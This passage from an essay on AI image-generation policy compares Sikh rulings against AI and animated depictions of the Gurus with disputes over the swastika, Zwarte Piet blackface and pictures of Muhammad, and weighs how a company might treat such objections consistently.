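On 2 May 2025 the acting jathedar, Kuldeep Singh Gargaj, asked film-makers to stop portraying the Gurus, including in AI animation, until the Akal Takht issued guidelines. About two weeks later Dhruv Rathee, an Indian YouTuber with more than 28 million followers, published a 25-minute video about Guru Gobind Singh and the Sikh general Banda Singh Bahadur. He had made the animation with AI and used the video to advertise a workshop on AI tools.

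The SGPC threatened legal action, according to The Week's *In soup for AI visuals of Sikh gurus* (2025), and a Delhi minister said a complaint had gone to the police. Rathee withdrew the video on 19 May. He said many viewers had liked it, but that some felt strongly that any animated depiction of the Gurus conflicted with their beliefs.

Critics also found mistakes. Amarjit Singh, a professor in Amritsar, complained that the video showed the young Guru crying after his father's death and showed his followers wearing plumes reserved for the Guru. Rathee could have corrected these errors without satisfying the SGPC, which objected to the animation itself. As with images of Muhammad, some people objected to any such depiction and others to what this one showed.

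On 31 July 2025 the SGPC emailed the operators of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Midjourney and other AI services. *SGPC Raises Objection To AI-Generated Misinformation On Sikhism* (Moudgil, 2025) reports that the SGPC complained of altered images of the Gurus and distorted scripture, and asked for immediate corrections. The Tribune's *SGPC writes to AI platforms, raises concern over 'wrong' information on Gurbani* reports that the SGPC had received complaints from India and abroad. The reported complaint was about distortion, so a company could have addressed much of it without refusing every picture of a Guru.

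In a letter dated 13 November 2025, the Akal Takht banned *Hind Di Chadar*, an animated film about the ninth Guru, and told the SGPC to ask the Indian and Punjab governments to stop its release, according to PTC News' *Sri Akal Takht Sahib orders immediate halt to Sikh animation film* (2025). The next day, Britain's film board rated the film for cinemas and warned only of moderate violence and threat, according to the BBFC's *Hind Di Chadar* (2025).

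On 28 December the Akal Takht banned the use of AI, animation or "cinematic imitation" to portray the Gurus, their families, Sikh warriors, martyrs and sacred ceremonies. According to Babushahi's *No AI films on Sikh Gurus, no beach or palace Anand Karaj* (2025), it also said nobody may make a film about Sikh history without the SGPC's approval. An image company could refuse to draw a Guru, but it could hardly ask the SGPC to approve every request for a Sikh battle scene.

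Since then, Sikh leaders have worried at least as much about words as about images. The SGPC set up an expert committee on AI in February 2026, after the journalist Harmeet Shah Singh found that a Sikh-branded chatbot was inventing verses of scripture, according to NewsDrum's *As India prepares for AI summit, Sikhs take lead*. Jagbani's *AI ਨਾਲ ਗੁਰਬਾਣੀ ਦੇ ਗਲਤ ਪ੍ਰਸਾਰ ਨੂੰ ਰੋਕਣ ਲਈ* (2026) reports that Gargaj called invented verses a serious challenge and that, the same week, a Sikh party leader in Delhi welcomed his initiative against false meanings and fake citations. For Sikhs the scripture is the living Guru, so an invented verse, which no image policy would cover, may misrepresent the Guru more directly than a drawing does.

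### Portraits on the wall

The SGPC also helped create the best-known picture of a Guru. It commissioned a portrait of Guru Nanak from the painter Sobha Singh, hung it in the Central Sikh Museum in Amritsar and printed copies on a massive scale, according to an article by Ami. Sidhu thinks most Sikh homes probably have one of Sobha Singh's paintings.

Kanika Singh, in *The Story of a Sikh Museum*, describes a museum in Delhi with 166 oil paintings, including portraits of the Gurus and scenes from their lives. Many of the paintings began as illustrations for a bank's calendars. Visitors cover their heads and take off their shoes. The committee that runs the museum forwarded the police complaint against Rathee, so it was almost certainly not objecting to every picture of a Guru.

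In practice, Sikh institutions accept paintings of the Gurus but forbid portraying them with actors, animation or AI films. The status of AI-generated still portraits is less clear. The December order, as Babushahi reports it, could cover any use of AI to portray a Guru, but Sikh Siyasat News' *Akal Takht Directive Prohibiting Films on Sikh Guru’s and Sikh Shaheed’s* describes a ban on showing the Gurus in films and videos. A month earlier, an SGPC official had said that depicting them through imagination or animation "in any form" was prohibited, according to The Free Press Journal's *SGPC Opposes Release Of Animation Film On Guru Tegh Bahadur* (2025). Taken literally, that would also prohibit the paintings in the SGPC's own museum, because every painter of the Gurus has relied on imagination.

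Some Sikhs condemn paintings of the Gurus. In 1951 an SGPC official proposed that a panel approve one uniform image of each Guru. The scholar Sahib Singh told him that even considering this was a step backwards and Sikhs should display the Gurus' words in their homes instead. A contributor to the Institute of Sikh Studies' *News & Views* says Sikhism allows no portrayal of the Gurus on paper or in stone, and fears that portraits will lead to idol worship.

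A ban on depicting the Sikh Gurus would be easier to enforce than a ban on depicting Muhammad, because the Gurus have familiar portraits. A filter could recognise Sobha Singh's Guru Nanak, with his white beard and raised hand, even if the user didn't name him.

### Does it help to have someone to ask?

A company that wants to follow Sikh opinion can consult the SGPC and the Akal Takht, which both issue dated resolutions. The SGPC has also contacted the companies itself. Unlike Al-Azhar, which has no authority over Shi'a, the Akal Takht claims to speak for all Sikhs.

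That claim has limits. Only Sikhs in Punjab and a few nearby areas elect the SGPC, so Sikhs in London and Vancouver have no vote. The rulings also change, so a company that followed the SGPC would have allowed an animated film about the Guru's sons in 2014 and refused one in 2022. Amarjit Singh told ThePrint that an SGPC committee he sat on discussed guidelines for film-makers in 2000, but that little came of it.

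Politics is a more serious difficulty. In June 2026 the Akal Takht declared Punjab's chief minister, Bhagwant Mann, an adversary of the Guru. The Wire's *Ahead of elections, Akal Takht declares Punjab CM Bhagwant Mann Guru's adversary* (2026) reports that one reason was a video said to show him sprinkling liquor on a picture of the ten Gurus. Mann had called the video an AI fake. Two laboratories found no sign of manipulation, but his party replied that the laboratories had not identified the man in it. The ruling came about six months before a state election, and a journalist in Amritsar called it politically motivated. The Akal Takht's previous jathedar, or head, had lost his post in March 2025, three months after punishing the leader of the Shiromani Akali Dal, the party that critics accuse of steering the institution.

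The Akal Takht's view of AI films may still be sincere, but a company that promised to obey its rulings would give whoever controls the institution power over its product. The company could instead treat the rulings as good evidence of what many observant Sikhs object to, and make its own decision.

### The swastika

Hindus, Buddhists and Jains have used the swastika as a sign of good fortune for centuries, and Hindu families draw it on doorsteps at Diwali. The Nazi party adopted it in 1920, and to many Jews and Roma it stands for the murder of their relatives. A company that refused to draw any swastika would treat a Diwali card as hate material, but drawing every one requested would help someone put a Nazi flag on a picture of the local synagogue.

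Legislators have often written exceptions into bans on Nazi symbols. Germany forbids public use of Nazi symbols but exempts art, research and teaching. When it proposed a ban across the European Union in 2007, Hindus in Britain protested, and Germany dropped the idea. The Australian state of Victoria banned the Nazi symbol in 2022 under its German name, *Hakenkreuz*, and exempted religious use of the swastika.

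An image generator can often distinguish the two uses by their surroundings: flower petals and oil lamps suggest Diwali, and a tilted black swastika in a white disc suggests the Nazi flag. OpenAI's Joanne Jang recognised in 2025 that hate symbols can have educational and cultural uses. A plain swastika with no background is harder to interpret. The company could ask the user what it is for, or draw it in the colours of a Diwali decoration, which would suit a Hindu family but be of little use to a neo-Nazi.

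A single standard works fairly well for the swastika because people on both sides can accept it. Hindu and Jewish leaders who met in Jerusalem in 2008 declared that the symbol was ancient and auspicious for Hindus and had no original connection with the Nazis. The Jewish leaders conceded nothing by agreeing, since they objected to the Nazi use. A Sunni scholar who forbids all pictures of Muhammad could not accept a similar compromise without giving up his rule.

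### The Zwarte Piet decision

Dutch families celebrate the feast of St Nicholas, or Sinterklaas, in early December. His helper is Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, whom white performers traditionally play with black face paint and an Afro wig. On 5 December 2020 a Facebook user in the Netherlands posted a 17-second video of a child meeting Sinterklaas and two Piets. One Piet offered the child a hat and said it would make the child look like a real Piet.

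Facebook had banned blackface worldwide that August, except in posts that condemned or raised awareness of it, and it removed the video. The user appealed, saying the post was for their child, who was happy with it. In April 2021 the Oversight Board upheld the removal.

The Board accepted that many Dutch people share the tradition without apparent racist intent. But a majority of its members thought the caricature was inseparable from racist stereotypes. They cited reports of discrimination and violence linked to Zwarte Piet, and of Black children who were afraid to go to school during the festival. They reasoned that one family video might do little harm, but that letting such posts accumulate on Facebook would help create a degrading environment for Black people.

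The minority saw too little evidence connecting this video to those harms. They agreed that blackface was offensive, but thought a rule based on cumulative harm was hard to distinguish from one that protects people from feeling offended. The members also criticised Facebook for not telling the user that it had removed the video under its blackface rule.

The majority had the better argument about a social network, where a Black child could see hundreds of Piets in a week. Their argument is weaker for an image generator, because nobody else sees a picture that stays on a parent's phone. By 2019 the national televised parade had replaced blackface with smudges of chimney soot, so the company could also offer a Piet with a sooty face instead, which would keep most of the tradition.

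Leaving the decision to the Dutch would not have been neutral either, because a rule that followed the majority would have let white Dutch people decide how much blackface their Black neighbours had to put up with. In opinion polls, a majority still supported Piet's traditional appearance in 2020, though support had fallen from about nine in ten in 2013 to little more than half.

### Four disputes compared

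| | Who objects | Whom the norm binds | Does context change the meaning? | Who can speak for the community? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhammad | Most Sunni authorities, to any depiction; Shi'i authorities, to disrespect | Disputed | Yes for the objection to insult, no for the objection to depiction | Nobody for all Muslims |
| Sikh Gurus | SGPC and Akal Takht, to films, animation and AI video | Everyone, as they apply it | The medium matters most | SGPC and Akal Takht, though some Sikhs dispute their rulings |
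| Swastika | Victims of Nazism, to Nazi use; Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, to a total ban | Everyone | Yes, almost completely | Nobody for everyone, but many leaders agree |
| Zwarte Piet | Many Black Dutch people, to blackface; defenders of the custom, to its removal | Everyone | The Board disagreed | Nobody |

The Sikh dispute most resembles the one about Muhammad. In both, religious institutions forbid even respectful portrayals and want outsiders to comply, though some believers keep pictures at home. The problem is therefore not unique to Islam. A standard that judges images by context can deal with most swastikas and some pictures of Zwarte Piet, but it cannot satisfy people who object to a respectful picture in any context.

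Zwarte Piet, who is traditionally played in blackface, is more relevant to the caricatures. A company that bans blackface because repeated stereotypes harm Black people needs a reason to allow the cartoon of Muhammad with a bomb in his turban, a drawing that Tariq Modood considered a racist comment on Muslims. It could argue that the drawing might be about terrorism, whereas blackface is always about race. That difference is real, but the drawing would still repeat the stereotype of the bearded Muslim with a bomb to the Danish newspaper's readers.

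### What equal treatment would require

Suppose a company refuses all pictures of Muhammad but no other images on religious grounds. It would then give the maker of the children's video the portrait of a Sikh Guru sought in Request E. Sikh leaders could fairly ask why the company follows Al-Azhar but not the Akal Takht.

A picture of Muhammad may hurt more people than a picture of a Sikh Guru, because there are nearly two billion Muslims and fewer than 30 million Sikhs. But a company that set its rules by counting believers would protect only the largest religions. Far more people have also died in disputes over pictures of Muhammad. That is relevant to safety, but if the company used it to justify the difference, Sikhs would learn that riots would get them more than emails and press statements do. It would also be inconsistent for the company to argue that Sikhs cannot mind very much because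 they hang the Gurus' portraits at home. Many Shi'a hang portraits of holy figures too, and the company refuses them.

To treat the two religions alike, the company could follow the strictest major institution in each. It would then refuse Request E, because the portrait is for a video, though it might draw the same Guru for a living-room wall. The maker could get around the rule by not mentioning the video. The household in Isfahan would still go without its portrait, and dissenting Sikhs would be in the same position.

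A policy that refused images of any religion's holy figures would apply the same rule to everyone but affect believers unequally. Muslims who accept Al-Azhar's ban would lose nothing, while Christians and Hindus would lose pictures they pray with.

The company could instead draw respectful pictures of anyone's holy figures and limit hateful pictures of them all in the same way. The video maker would get the Guru's portrait. Al-Azhar and the Akal Takht would both be dissatisfied for the same reason, but neither could say the company had made an exception for the other.

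The company could still take the Sikh objection seriously by telling the video maker, before it generates any images, that the SGPC and the Akal Takht forbid films that show the Gurus. The maker could then tell the story through the Guru's words instead, or go ahead and face criticism. If the company gave that notice about a Guru, it should give a similar one to users who ask for images of Muhammad, and that notice would have to say that Sunni and Shi'i authorities disagree about depicting him.
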